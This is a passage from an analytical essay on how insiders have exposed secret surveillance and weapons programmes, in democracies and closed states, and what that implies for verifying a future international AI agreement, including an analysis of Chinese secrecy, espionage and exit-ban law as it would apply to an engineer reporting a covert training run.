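The court orders were themselves secret. USA Today had reported in 2006 that phone companies were giving the NSA their customers' records, but the government did not confirm it. In June 2013 the Guardian published a court order, supplied by Snowden, that required Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. Snowden has said that he first raised concerns with colleagues and supervisors. The NSA replied that it could find only one email from him, asking a legal question. Snowden flew to Hong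 Kong before the stories appeared, and later to Moscow, where he still lives. The United States charged him under the Espionage Act.

Edward Snowden's disclosure came closest to ending a programme. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise the bulk collection of phone records, and Congress stopped it the same year. He also released much about spying on foreign targets, which American law generally allows. People who welcomed the phone records story could reasonably think he had given away far more than he needed to.

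### Witness K

Witness K followed the official route more closely than any of the others but was still criminally convicted. He helped bug Timor-Leste's cabinet room in 2004, while Australia and Timor-Leste were negotiating over oil and gas in the sea between them. Human Rights Watch (2018) reports that he complained to Australia's inspector-general of intelligence in 2007 and then, with the inspector-general's approval, consulted a lawyer, Bernard Collaery. The inspector-general agreed he could disclose his evidence in related legal proceedings, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Story of the Shameful Timor Prosecution*.

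Timor-Leste used Witness K's written statement when it challenged its treaty with Australia before an arbitration tribunal at The Hague. In December 2013, before he could testify, Australian agents searched his home and his lawyer's office. The government also cancelled his passport to keep him in the country, even though he had already obtained permission from the responsible official. Of the five insiders, he came nearest to what Rotblat had in mind, because he tried to give evidence about his own state to an international body.

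Timor-Leste got a better boundary in a treaty signed in 2018 after a separate conciliation process, but it is not clear how much the disclosure contributed. Australia charged Witness K and Collaery a few months later. Witness K pleaded guilty and received a suspended sentence in 2021, and a new government dropped the case against Collaery in 2022, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Collaery secrecy saga ends, underscoring the need for transparency, whistleblowing reform* (2024).

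### Why ordinary whistleblower law does not cover them

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 forbids agencies to punish most American federal employees for taking evidence of wrongdoing to the press. The Act does not protect public disclosure of classified information, and it excludes the staff of the NSA, the CIA and other intelligence agencies. A presidential order forbids officials to classify information to hide a crime. An employee who thinks they have done so can challenge the classification internally, but cannot publish the information on their own judgment.

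Insiders who disclose secrets in the United States risk prosecution under the Espionage Act of 1917. The Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison for each count, to give national defence information to anyone not entitled to receive it, if the person disclosing it has reason to believe that it could harm the United States or help a foreign country. It has no public-interest exception, and courts have generally refused to let defendants argue that their motives were good. At Ellsberg's trial, the judge would not let him tell the jury why he had copied the papers. A harsher section covers delivering secrets to foreign governments, so without a clause like Rotblat's, even a conscientious report to a treaty inspector could look much like spying.

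The remaining channel is the inspector general, an official inside the agency who investigates misconduct. Under a 1998 law, an intelligence employee can bring an inspector general an "urgent concern", such as a serious violation of law, but not a disagreement about policy. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible and sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees in Congress. The 1998 law did not ban retaliation. A presidential directive added a ban in 2012, but Congress did not extend protection to contractors, which Snowden had been, until 2018. Courts still rarely review decisions to revoke security clearances, and losing a clearance can end a career.

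The wiretapping programme was a hard test of this channel. The NSA's inspector general did not get access to it until August 2002, ten months after it began. The White House kept the president's orders secret from most of the staff running the programme, and some broke rules they had never read. In February 2003 the inspector general learned that the NSA had not reported some violations to its overseers because none of them had clearance to read the report.

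He did put some of this right, by getting staff written explanations of the rules and having violations reported to the White House. But he had also accepted that the president's orders allowed the bulk collection of internet records, until Justice Department lawyers decided in 2004 that the law did not. An inspector general can catch people who disobey orders, but the channel is much weaker when the president has ordered the violation and government lawyers have called it legal. (Staff at private AI companies, whose work is mostly unclassified, fall under different rules.)

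### Secrets that held

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and the American public did not learn of it until August 1945. The US Army's official history records more than 1,500 investigations of classified information reaching unauthorised people, and in 1944 the Cleveland Press ran an article about a mysterious "forbidden city" in New Mexico. But wartime censorship discouraged newspapers from following up such hints, and no insider made the project public.

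Some Manhattan Project insiders passed secrets to the Soviet Union. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* estimates that spies made up less than 0.1% of employees and passed on about 10,000 pages of material. One of the most important, the physicist Ted Hall, was 19 when he approached a Soviet representative in New York and offered his help. The project's director, General Leslie Groves, worried a good deal that Congress would find out about the project and cut his budget, and its secrecy worked better against Congress than against Soviet intelligence. Soon after the bombs were dropped, the government published an official account, partly to limit disclosures by journalists and former employees.

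The Manhattan Project's secrecy was less impressive than the size of its workforce suggests, because most employees did not know what they were making. Rotblat, who did know, left in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not building a bomb. At his superiors' request, he did not tell his colleagues why. No treaty banned the work, and the country was at war. Still, Rotblat later wanted a legal duty to report, but he left quietly when he objected to a secret weapons programme himself.

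The United States kept the design of its stealth aircraft, which are hard to see on radar, secret in peacetime, but the public knew by 1980 that it was developing them. Lockheed flew a prototype in 1977, the F-117 attack aircraft entered service in 1983, and the Pentagon acknowledged it in November 1988. The defence secretary had confirmed in 1980, after press leaks, that the United States was working on stealth technology. Eight years of rumour did not reveal the design, and a model of a supposed stealth fighter that a toy company sold in 1986 looked nothing like the real one. Had such aircraft been banned, inspectors would have known early on that there was something to look for.

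Few of the people who worked on these projects had a reason of conscience to expose them, because they thought they were helping to win a war or defend the country, and the work was legal. Ellsberg, Tamm, Snowden and Witness K all believed that their government had deceived its citizens or acted unlawfully. A treaty that banned such work could therefore make insiders more likely to speak. This is the most encouraging inference from the cases, but they don't directly support it, because none of these insiders exposed a breach of an arms agreement.

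Delay is a more awkward problem for a verifier. More than 500 people had access to the wiretapping programme within nine months, and some of those who dealt with it thought it was illegal. The United States had a free press, yet the public heard nothing for four years. Even Tamm's call came two and a half years after the programme started, by which time a covert AI project that needed eighteen months could have finished.

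Well-known cases are also a biased sample, because they are the ones in which somebody succeeded. We know about Tamm's colleague who thought the surveillance illegal only because he told a reporter about her, and a programme that nobody exposed and no government declassified is missing from any list. Some of the missing cases would count in insiders' favour, since the public has no reason to hear about an internal complaint that quietly stops a bad project. The resignation threats of March 2004 became public only after the wiretapping had leaked. Five successes therefore cannot show how often insiders speak. Estimating that requires programmes chosen without regard to how they ended, and some count of the people who kept quiet.

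## How have secret weapons programmes in closed states come to light?

Insiders have exposed secret weapons programmes in closed states too. Most told a foreign government rather than the public or an international body, and most spoke at least ten years after the work began. Five cases are reasonably well documented.

| Programme | Began | Who disclosed it | Who received the information |
|---|---|---|---|
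| Soviet biological weapons | 1973–74 | Vladimir Pasechnik, 1989; Ken Alibek, 1992 | British and US governments |
| Taiwan's nuclear weapons work | 1960s | Chang Hsien-yi, 1984–88 | CIA |
| Soviet and Russian nerve agents | Soviet period | Vil Mirzayanov, 1991–92 | Newspapers in Moscow and Baltimore |
| Iraqi biological weapons | 1974 | Hussein Kamel, 1995 | UN and IAEA inspectors, in Jordan |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz | By 2001 | An exile group, 2002 | Press conference in Washington |

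Taiwan belongs on the list because the Nationalist Party ruled it under martial law until 1987.

### The Soviet Union's germ weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and began breaking it almost at once. According to *Nuclear Blindness* (Davis, 1999), Soviet leaders did not believe that the United States would be foolish enough to give up its own germ weapons, and in 1973 and 1974 the Politburo set up and funded the organisation later known as Biopreparat. Biopreparat posed as a civilian business and employed several thousand scientists and technicians, according to The Irish Times's *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*.

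Western governments had one strong hint of the Soviet programme in 1979, when anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The CIA suspected weapons research, but for another ten years nobody abroad knew how large the programme was. In October 1989 Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris while visiting France. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he showed that the Soviet effort was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated.

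*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) draws on Kremlin papers that a Central Committee staff member had collected. Soviet officials realised that Pasechnik could expose them, and in December 1989 they decided to keep up the story about Sverdlovsk. In January the Foreign Ministry proposed exchanging a little information with the Americans. The defence minister objected that this would contradict everything the Soviet Union had claimed, and the Foreign Ministry backed down the next day.

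Britain and the United States were slow as well. President George H. W. Bush met Mikhail Gorbachev at Malta five weeks after the defection and did not raise the subject, as they had Germany's future and much else to discuss. The British and American ambassadors delivered a secret protest on 14 May 1990. On 1 August the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons." The first Western experts visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, fifteen months after Pasechnik's arrival, and left more suspicious than when they came. Soviet officials continued to stonewall, as did Russian officials after the Soviet Union collapsed. The convention has no inspectorate, so Pasechnik had no international body to tell, and the governments he told had no right to inspect the sites.

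Alibek, an army colonel, left for the United States with his family in 1992, after seventeen years in Biopreparat. In *Biohazard*, he writes that he gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of its work. According to Chas (2022), the two men's disclosures included the mass production of smallpox virus for use as a weapon. But even Biopreparat's managers lacked clearance to learn how the Defence Ministry made its main decisions about these weapons. A defector from a well-compartmented programme can therefore describe a laboratory in detail without knowing what the government plans to do with the product.

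Secrecy also continued in Britain after Pasechnik arrived. The Spectator (1993) claimed to be the first British publication to name him, more than three years later. During that time, citizens of other countries in the convention had no way to know that one of its leading members was breaking it on a huge scale.

### Speaking out in Moscow

Mirzayanov is the only one of these insiders who went to the press in his own country. He was a chemist at a secret Moscow laboratory that developed the nerve agents known as Novichok. According to Outskirts Press's *Biography of Dr. Vil Mirzayanov*, he first tried to change things through the usual channels at his institute, but it rebuffed him. In 1991 he hinted at the programme in a short newspaper article. Only his employer and the KGB seem to have noticed it, and he lost his job. In the autumn of 1992 he spoke to the Baltimore Sun and wrote an article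 for Moscow News with another chemist, Lev Fyodorov. He reported that his laboratory had produced a chemical weapon more potent than any previously known, but he gave no formulas at the time.

The police arrested both men that October. They released Fyodorov the same day but held Mirzayanov in Lefortovo, a former KGB jail, for 12 days, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). He faced two to five years in prison for disclosing state secrets. The authorities would not tell him exactly what he had disclosed, because that was also a state secret. He refused to attend his closed trial in January 1994, and prosecutors dropped the charges in March, after protests from the US government, scientists and human rights groups.

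Vil Mirzayanov's success in exposing Russia's secret chemical weapons programme depended heavily on timing. Russia had a partly free press by 1992, and Boris Yeltsin's government cared what Washington thought of it. Ten years earlier, no Soviet newspaper would have printed his story, and he would probably have spent much longer in prison.

It is less clear that Mirzayanov exposed a violation. Yeltsin had said in January 1992 that Russia would stop producing chemical weapons, but no treaty yet banned making them. General Anatoly Kuntsevich, a Yeltsin adviser, told an American reporter that Russia had never renounced defensive research and was not stockpiling Novichok, the reporter later recalled in the NZ Herald. According to Arab News's *The scientist who leaked Russia's Novichok 'conspiracy'*, Mirzayanov has argued that the Chemical Weapons Convention, which states began signing in 1993,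 left Novichok off its lists because Russia had kept it secret. His articles came out just after negotiators had settled the treaty's text. Proekt points out that the Russian Foreign Ministry repeatedly denied in 2018 that Novichok had ever existed, even though Russia had put Mirzayanov on trial for revealing it.

### The CIA's man in Taiwan

Chang worked for a foreign intelligence service while still in his job, and his disclosures confirmed what the United States had suspected for many years. The CIA had concluded by 1974 that Taiwan was running its nuclear programme with a weapon in mind, according to the Taipei Times (1999). The National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* describes the years that followed. In 1976 the United States protested, and Taiwan promised to stay away from reprocessing, the step that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. In 1977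 inspectors noticed suspicious activity at Taiwan's nuclear research institute, and Taiwan agreed to redirect the research. In 1978 an American team found signs of secret uranium enrichment, and Washington protested again. Taiwan gave way each time but continued the programme.

Chang became deputy director of that institute. According to NDTV, the CIA approached him around 1969 or 1970, but he was not interested. It approached him again in 1980, and he agreed to talk and took a long lie-detector test. He became a formal informant in 1984. In January 1988 the CIA took him out of Taiwan with his wife and three children. He has said that a US-registered company supplied a work visa as cover. According to the National Security Archive, American officials moved him because his information was specific enough for Taiwanese intelligence to identify him as the source. Taiwan issued a warrant for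 his arrest in March.

By then Taiwan had done what the Americans wanted. It had stopped building a secret plant that could have produced plutonium and had shut down a reactor, as the Los Angeles Times's *The World* (1988) reported that month. Of the five cases, this is the clearest success, because an insider's report helped to stop a nuclear programme before it had produced a bomb. The United States also had an advantage that few treaties can count on, because Taiwan relied on it for protection from China and could hardly refuse. Washington didn't need to persuade any other government that the evidence was good, and it kept the matter out of international bodies.

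### Kamel and the chicken house

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to inspect it. Iraq insisted for four years that it had done only limited research on biological weapons. In August 1995 Kamel, who was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and had run the banned programmes, fled to Jordan. People often credit him with exposing the biological weapons, but the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) has a more complicated sequence:

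- In early 1995 UNSCOM confronted Iraq with evidence that in 1988 it had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its civilian laboratories could use (this step is from the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, a US presidential commission's account of the intelligence on Iraq).
- On 1 July Iraq admitted an offensive biological programme but denied that it had put any germs or toxins into weapons.
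- On 4 August it handed over what it described as a full disclosure, which repeated the denial.
- On 7 August Kamel left Baghdad.
- On 17 August Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads. (The WMD Commission gives 157 bombs.)
- On 20 August Iraqi officials sent the inspectors to a farm that they said was Kamel's, where a locked chicken house held well over half a million pages of documents.
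- On 22 August UNSCOM and IAEA officials interviewed Kamel in Amman.

Inspectors had forced the first admission by following trade records. Kamel's flight forced the second, but Iraq made it five days before he spoke to the inspectors. The government didn't know what he would tell them and evidently preferred to give its own version first. It blamed him for all the concealment. The Independent reported that the documents looked surprisingly clean for papers from a chicken farm, and UNSCOM believed that Iraq was still withholding other documents, including production records. UNSCOM nonetheless told the Security Council in 1999 that its eight years of work fell into two parts, before and after Kamel's departure.

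Iraq made its admission ten days after his flight, whereas Britain and the United States needed fifteen months to get into Biopreparat. Inspectors were already in Iraq, with sweeping legal rights, and Iraq badly wanted the Council to lift its sanctions. An insider's information, or even the threat of it, seems to be much more useful to a verifier who can act on it at once.

Kamel had run the programmes himself and now wanted to work against the regime, so he was hardly a whistleblower, but he is the only person in the five cases who met international inspectors. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) records that he answered questions for about three hours and told them that two missile launchers were hidden with a unit of special guards. It also records that he called a document supposedly addressed to him a fake, which the IAEA had also judged it to be. He returned to Iraq in February 1996,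 and the regime's men killed him within days.

Kamel also said that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons, and American searches after the 2003 invasion largely confirmed this. When the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, made the case for war to the Security Council, he cited Kamel on the weapons Iraq had made but left out his statement that they were gone, an omission that FAIR, a media watchdog, criticised.

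### Who found Natanz?

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, held a press conference in Washington and named two secret nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak. NDU Press's *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002-2006* (2012) describes the worldwide attention this drew. The group credited sources inside the Iranian government, according to Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002). If so, people in a closed state passed information to exiles, who could speak without fear of arrest.

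Others doubt it. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a specialist blog, cites reporting by Mark Hibbs that US analysts had suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz for about a year, based on satellite images and purchasing records. The United States had given the IAEA the site's exact coordinates in mid-2002, a few weeks before the press conference. The Christian Science Monitor's *Imminent Iran nuclear threat?* reports that many people believe Israeli intelligence passed the evidence to the exiles.

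The exiles made an important mistake when they described Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel. Iran was building it to enrich uranium. A foreign intelligence service that wanted to cause Iran trouble would presumably have mentioned enrichment, which is far more alarming, so the error fits a little better with local sources who had seen the building work but not the plans. But the exiles could also have garbled an accurate briefing from such a service, and the published evidence does not settle which happened.

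What the press conference certainly did was make the matter public. The group's supporters, writing in Space War, quote a Washington research centre's judgment that its revelations triggered the IAEA's visits to Tehran. The IAEA already had the coordinates, but a private tip from one member state is much easier to leave alone than a story in every newspaper. For the question of how much a verifier needs insiders, though, Natanz is weak evidence. On Hibbs's account, satellites and purchasing records had found the site within about a year. (They had not found the research that came before it. Iran later told the IAEA that it had been working on centrifuges since the mid-1980s.)

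### Curveball

An informant who wants asylum, or wants a government overthrown, has reasons to tell intelligence officers what they hope to hear. The most damaging example is Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer in Germany codenamed Curveball, who falsely claimed that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile laboratories. The Germans would not let the Americans question him. The US Defense Intelligence Agency passed on what the Germans sent, in almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001, without trying to check his story. In October 2002 American agencies declared with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, and US Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated the claim about mobile laboratories at the UN in February 2003.

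The WMD Commission found that the agencies had relied almost entirely on Curveball. Three other informants each gave one report that seemed to support him. One later retracted his. American officials had already judged another to be a fabricator, but nobody had withdrawn his report.

There were warnings that Curveball might be unreliable. In April 2002 another foreign intelligence service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Satellite pictures showed a wall blocking the path supposedly used by the trailers he had described, but analysts speculated that it was a temporary structure the Iraqis had put up to fool them. In December 2002 a CIA officer wrote that Curveball had been more forthcoming when he needed help with resettlement and less helpful once he had it.

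After the invasion of Iraq, investigators talked to Curveball's former supervisors and family. His office had fired him in 1995, the year he said its secret programme began, and he was not in Iraq when he claimed to have been at the scene of an accident that killed twelve people. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004, more than a year after the war started. In 2011 he admitted that he had lied and said he was proud to have helped topple Saddam Hussein, according to Kundnani (2011). He may not bear all the blame. *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that German intelligence officers said he had never claimed to make germ weapons or to have seen anyone else do so, and that Washington had exaggerated what he said.

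Inspections are the obvious remedy for a false tip, but Curveball's story was unusually hard to test, because mobile laboratories would exist precisely in order to dodge inspectors. Suppose a verifier thinks a tip is true with probability $p$, and that one search would find a real laboratory with probability $d$. If the search finds nothing, the verifier should now believe the tip with probability

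$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $d = 0.6$ (both invented for illustration), one empty search cuts the probability that the laboratory exists from 50% to 29%. If the laboratory is on a lorry and $d$ is only 0.1, one empty search cuts it to 47%, and ten independent searches still leave it at about 26%. CIA analysts told a senior official that UNSCOM's years of fruitless searching showed how well hidden the laboratories were, when every empty search should have lowered their confidence at least a little.

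A verifier of an AI agreement could face the same problem. A report of a small group of movable chips in an unknown building would be about as hard to disprove as a report of a laboratory on a lorry. Informants are much more useful if they name things that inspectors can check, such as an address, a supplier or a former colleague, and if the verifier can speak to them directly.

### Do closed states really keep secrets better?

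Some people make a decent argument from these cases that closed states leak too, and that the difference between regimes matters less than it seems. The Soviet Union, one of the most secretive states of the century, lost an institute director and a senior manager within three years. The insiders who made disclosures in closed states were also much more senior than those in democracies. Chang was second in command at his institute and Kamel had run the whole effort, whereas Tamm and Snowden were fairly junior. The delays were not clearly longer either. Israel's weapons plant stayed out of the newspapers for almost thirty years, about twice as long as Pasechnik's colleagues kept Biopreparat from British intelligence. An insider who flees a closed state may also be welcomed by its rivals, while Witness K and Vanunu were convicted of crimes.

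The nuclear record also gives this view some support. Baker notes that none of the secret programmes that the older IAEA inspections missed had produced a weapon before it was discovered or abandoned.

But these cases, like the democratic ones, are those that somebody exposed, and in several others nobody did so in time. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) points out that the CIA missed Iraq's biological weapons programme before the Gulf War and South Africa's in the 1980s. In November 1990 American analysts thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had seen no coordinated programme. Defectors helped correct that estimate, but only after Iraq had lost the war and let inspectors in.

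Insiders seem to come forward when the regime loses control or lets them travel. Several thousand people worked for the Soviet Union's Biopreparat, and apparently nobody defected from it for about fifteen years. Pasechnik left during a trip to France two weeks before the Berlin Wall fell, and Alibek and Mirzayanov acted as the Soviet state was breaking up or just after it collapsed. (Taiwan lifted martial law six months before Chang left, but he had already been talking to the CIA for years.) A verifier cannot arrange either condition, and a government that worries about leaks can stop its key scientists from going abroad.

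The more serious objection is about speed. Exposure helps only if it comes early enough for other governments to act. If $D$ is the time until an insider speaks, $R$ the time others then need to respond, and $T$ the time the cheating government needs to reach its goal, then exposure prevents the harm only when

$$D + R < T.$$

Taiwan met this condition because it wanted to be able to build a bomb quickly if it ever had to, but was in no hurry to build one, so $T$ was very long. The Soviet Union had already been producing weapons for years when Pasechnik spoke. If a covert AI project needed eighteen months and the response took fifteen, as it did over Biopreparat, even a defector who left on the first day would be too late to do much good. With inspectors in place and a response as quick as Iraq's in 1995, a defector could speak after sixteen or seventeen months and still be in time.

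People who thought their work endangered everyone might speak sooner than these insiders did. Mirzayanov was alarmed by the weapons themselves, and he acted within a year or two after it became safe, or nearly safe, to do so. But none of the five cases involves a danger that insiders expected within months, so they can't show whether urgency shortens the delay.

Even late exposure may deter some cheating, because a government that expects to be found out eventually has to weigh the sanctions and embarrassment that would follow. This would discourage a government that needs to hide an arsenal for decades, but it would do very little to stop one that expects a decisive advantage within two years.

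## What does Chinese law do to an AI insider who reports abroad?

A Chinese engineer who told an international AI agency about a covert training run would very probably commit a crime as soon as the agency received the message. Giving state secrets to a foreign body carries a basic sentence of five to ten years in prison, and courts can impose the death penalty in the gravest cases. The relevant articles contain no exception for people who report wrongdoing or for secrets about treaty violations. But Chinese law also encourages citizens to report many things to their own government, so a lot depends on whether the government ordered the run or a company hid it from everyone.

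### What counts as a secret

China last revised its State Secrets Law in February 2024. The National People's Congress's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines a state secret as a matter with a vital bearing on national security and interests that officials have classified by legal procedure and that only a limited number of people may know for a certain time. The subjects include science and technology and economic development, as well as defence and diplomacy. Every citizen has a duty to guard such secrets. Ross (2024) points out in *China Revised the State Secrets Law* that the revision kept the law's original broad definition.

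A training run at a private company is therefore not a state secret until officials classify it. An engineer could not safely rely on this, because the Criminal Law also punishes people who give foreigners "intelligence". The Supreme People's Court defined the term in an interpretation that took effect in January 2001, partly translated in the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Interpretations of Certain Issues Regarding the Specific Laws to be Used*. It covers anything that involves the security and interests of the nation and that is not public or, under the relevant regulations, should not be. If an item has no secrecy marking but the supplier knew or should have known that it bore on national security, courts treat it as a state secret.

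The national secrecy administration, or one of its provincial offices, decides during the case whether an item was secret and at what level. So the engineer cannot know in advance whether the information will be ruled secret, and the government that makes the ruling may be the one that wanted the run hidden. Even a run with no bearing on national security would be risky to report, because supplying trade secrets to overseas bodies has also been a crime under the Criminal Law since 2021.

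The 2024 revision added "work secrets". These are matters that state bodies and other "units" produce or obtain while performing their functions, and that are not state secrets but would have some adverse effect if disclosed. Some foreign businesses feared that this could cover almost anything. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the revision mostly clarified the text and did not increase the risks for companies. The wording gives this view some support, because "performing their functions" suits a government office better than a private laboratory. The category would still matter for verification, because an official who checked companies' declarations under an AI agreement and noticed that one was false would know at least a work secret.

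### When a report becomes a crime

In an invented case, Lin is an engineer at a private AI company in Shanghai, and China has signed an agreement that requires companies to declare every large training run. She discovers that 8,000 chips her company has listed as idle have been training a model for two months. She does not know whether the government approved this.

Lin breaks no law by finding this out in the course of her work. If the run is classified, she can be disciplined under Article 57 of the State Secrets Law as soon as she copies the logs without permission or mentions the run in a private message. Article 62 provides for prosecution when the breach amounts to a crime (official Chinese text, reproduced by NPC Observer, 2024).

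She commits the serious crime when she sends what she knows to the international agency. Article 111 of the *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China*, in China Daily's edition (2020), covers anyone who "illegally provides state secrets or intelligence" to an overseas organisation, institution or individual. The recipient does not have to be a spy agency, so a newspaper or a treaty inspectorate would do. The article does not require that Lin took money or meant to harm China. The Supreme People's Court set the sentences mainly by the level of secrecy:

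| What the person gave to a foreign recipient | Sentence |
|---|---|
| A secret at the lowest level, or "intelligence" | Up to 5 years |
| A secret at the middle level, or at least three at the lowest | 5 to 10 years |
| A top secret, or at least three at the middle level | 10 years to life, or death in the gravest cases |

Serious harm to national security can lead to a heavier sentence whatever the information's classification. This sentencing scale works against verifiers because it tends to punish the most important reports most heavily. A government that set up a covert AI programme would probably classify it top secret, and a single report about it would then carry at least ten years in prison. Reporting a company's minor, unclassified breach would carry a lighter penalty.

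The court's interpretation applies the same sentences to information sent abroad over the internet. If Lin instead published it online for everyone, a serious case would come under Article 398, which has a maximum sentence of seven years. On paper, publishing could therefore be less risky for her than telling one inspector in confidence. She couldn't rely on this, because prosecutors might argue that she meant the post for foreigners. The post might also be taken down quickly, because Chinese network operators must stop transmitting suspected state secrets, keep the records and inform the authorities.

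Three other laws add to her difficulties. The first is the National People's Congress's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), which defines espionage to include not only work for spy agencies but also working with any overseas institution to illegally supply it with secrets, intelligence or other material related to national security or national interests. ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, warns that the terms are so vague that almost any document could qualify. China's Ministry of State Security has replied that the law targets a very small number of illegal acts, according to Global Times' *National security authorities refute speculations that China's Counter-Espionage Law poses data security* (2023). That may well be how the ministry applies the law, but a report about a hidden AI project would fit the definition much more clearly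 than most of the business dealings that worried foreign companies.

Once an investigation starts, state security officers can search Lin, examine her devices and question her for up to 24 hours at a time. Her colleagues cannot legally refuse to give evidence. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 also obliges all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. If officers asked who had opened the training logs, her employer could not legally protect her, even if it wanted to.

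The National People's Congress's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) matters less for Lin than for her company. Article 36 bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to an overseas judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. Violators can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $740,000) if the consequences are serious. It is unclear whether an AI inspectorate would count as a law enforcement body, and Lin's memories are not stored data. But a company that wanted to prove its innocence by handing over its logs might need Beijing's permission first.

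### The routes open to the engineer

Lin's safest option is to complain to her managers, which could work if one team had been using the chips without their knowledge.

Lin could also go to the ministry that oversees the agreement. If the company has deceived the government too, her report is legal, officials have every reason to welcome it, and they can stop the run within days. They also decide whether the international agency hears of it. But if the government ordered the run, the ministry may already know, or the official she tells may not be cleared for the programme, which would make her complaint an unauthorised disclosure. She has to choose without knowing which situation she is in.

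Rotblat hoped that monitoring offices inside a country would make reporting easier, but under present Chinese law an office in Shanghai would not help much. Article 37 of the State Secrets Law lets government bodies and other institutions pass secrets to foreign organisations, including those with premises in China, under state rules. It gives individuals no such procedure. An employee who took the same information to the office would still fall under Article 111 of the Criminal Law, and state security officers could watch who went in.

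Making the report during a trip abroad would not make it legal. Article 7 of the *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (Lexiscn, 2011) applies the law to Chinese citizens who commit its crimes outside the country. Lin would be out of the courts' reach only while she stayed abroad.

Reporting to a foreign government carries the greatest legal risk. Under Article 110, a person who joins an espionage organisation or accepts a mission from it faces ten years to life in prison, or three to ten years in minor cases. If an intelligence officer heard Lin's story and then asked her to go back and find the data centre's address, agreeing would make her a spy under this article. International agencies should be careful too, because an inspector who asked an insider to collect more evidence would make it much easier for prosecutors to allege collusion.

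### Who may leave the country

Pasechnik and Alibek exposed the Soviet programme only after leaving the country, so China's travel rules may matter as much as its prison sentences. Some of these rules are official and public, while others are known only from press reports citing unnamed sources.

Under the State Secrets Law, people in classified posts need approval to travel abroad, and officials must refuse it if they think the trip would endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests. After leaving such a post, a person goes through a cooling-off period that limits travel and new employment, and the duty of secrecy continues afterwards. The law leaves the length of the cooling-off period to other regulations. If it were two years, an engineer who resigned in protest on the first day of an eighteen-month covert project could not lawfully leave China until the project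 was over.

The Counter-Espionage Law also applies to people outside classified posts. The Ministry of State Security can bar any citizen from leaving China for a period if it thinks the person might harm national security once abroad, even if they have done nothing wrong.

A new State Council regulation took effect on 15 September 2026. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets the commerce ministry and other departments bar citizens from leaving China if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. Another clause allows an exit ban of six months to three years on someone who comes home after endangering national security abroad. Officials normally have to explain a ban in writing, but they may keep it secret from the person if disclosure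 could affect national security, so Lin might learn about hers at the airport.

Sources disagree about how much the regulation changes. AFP called the restrictions sweeping (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026), while the announcement on gov.cn, the government's website, focused on safety warnings for travellers. Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stress that officials can impose the technology ban only for an actual violation, not just because of someone's job or employer. But they advise AI researchers, among others, to check before travelling whether export controls cover what they know. Timewell (2026), a consultancy, had found no implementing rules and no reported use of the technology ban by 6 November 2026.

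The reported travel restrictions are tighter, and they do depend on who people are. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval for any trip abroad. According to the Straits Times' version of the story, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, officials choose people for their importance to the country, whatever their rank or employer. China had long had such controls for nuclear scientists and executives of state firms. The article also cites a Financial Times report that the authorities had barred two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving China during an investigation of its sale to Meta. Manus had moved from China to Singapore.

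In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did not respond to a request for comment. Neither Bloomberg story gives the legal basis for the curbs, and it is unclear how many people they affect. The two stories are consistent with each other and with the direction of the published rules, so the broad outline is probably right.

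The family rule would be a particular obstacle to defectors. The CIA took Chang out of Taiwan with his wife and children, and Alibek brought his family to the United States. An engineer whose relatives cannot travel would have to defect without them and leave them to face the consequences. Bloomberg also suggests that ambitious engineers may go abroad earlier in their careers, before the restrictions apply to them. If so, fewer of the people most inclined to leave will end up inside a covert programme.

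### Recent sentences

The authorities have publicised several severe punishments since late 2024:

- In November 2024 the Ministry of State Security announced a death sentence for a former employee of a state agency, surnamed Zhang, who had given top-secret material to foreign spies after leaving his job, according to The Independent's *Chinese engineer sentenced to death for leaking state secrets*.
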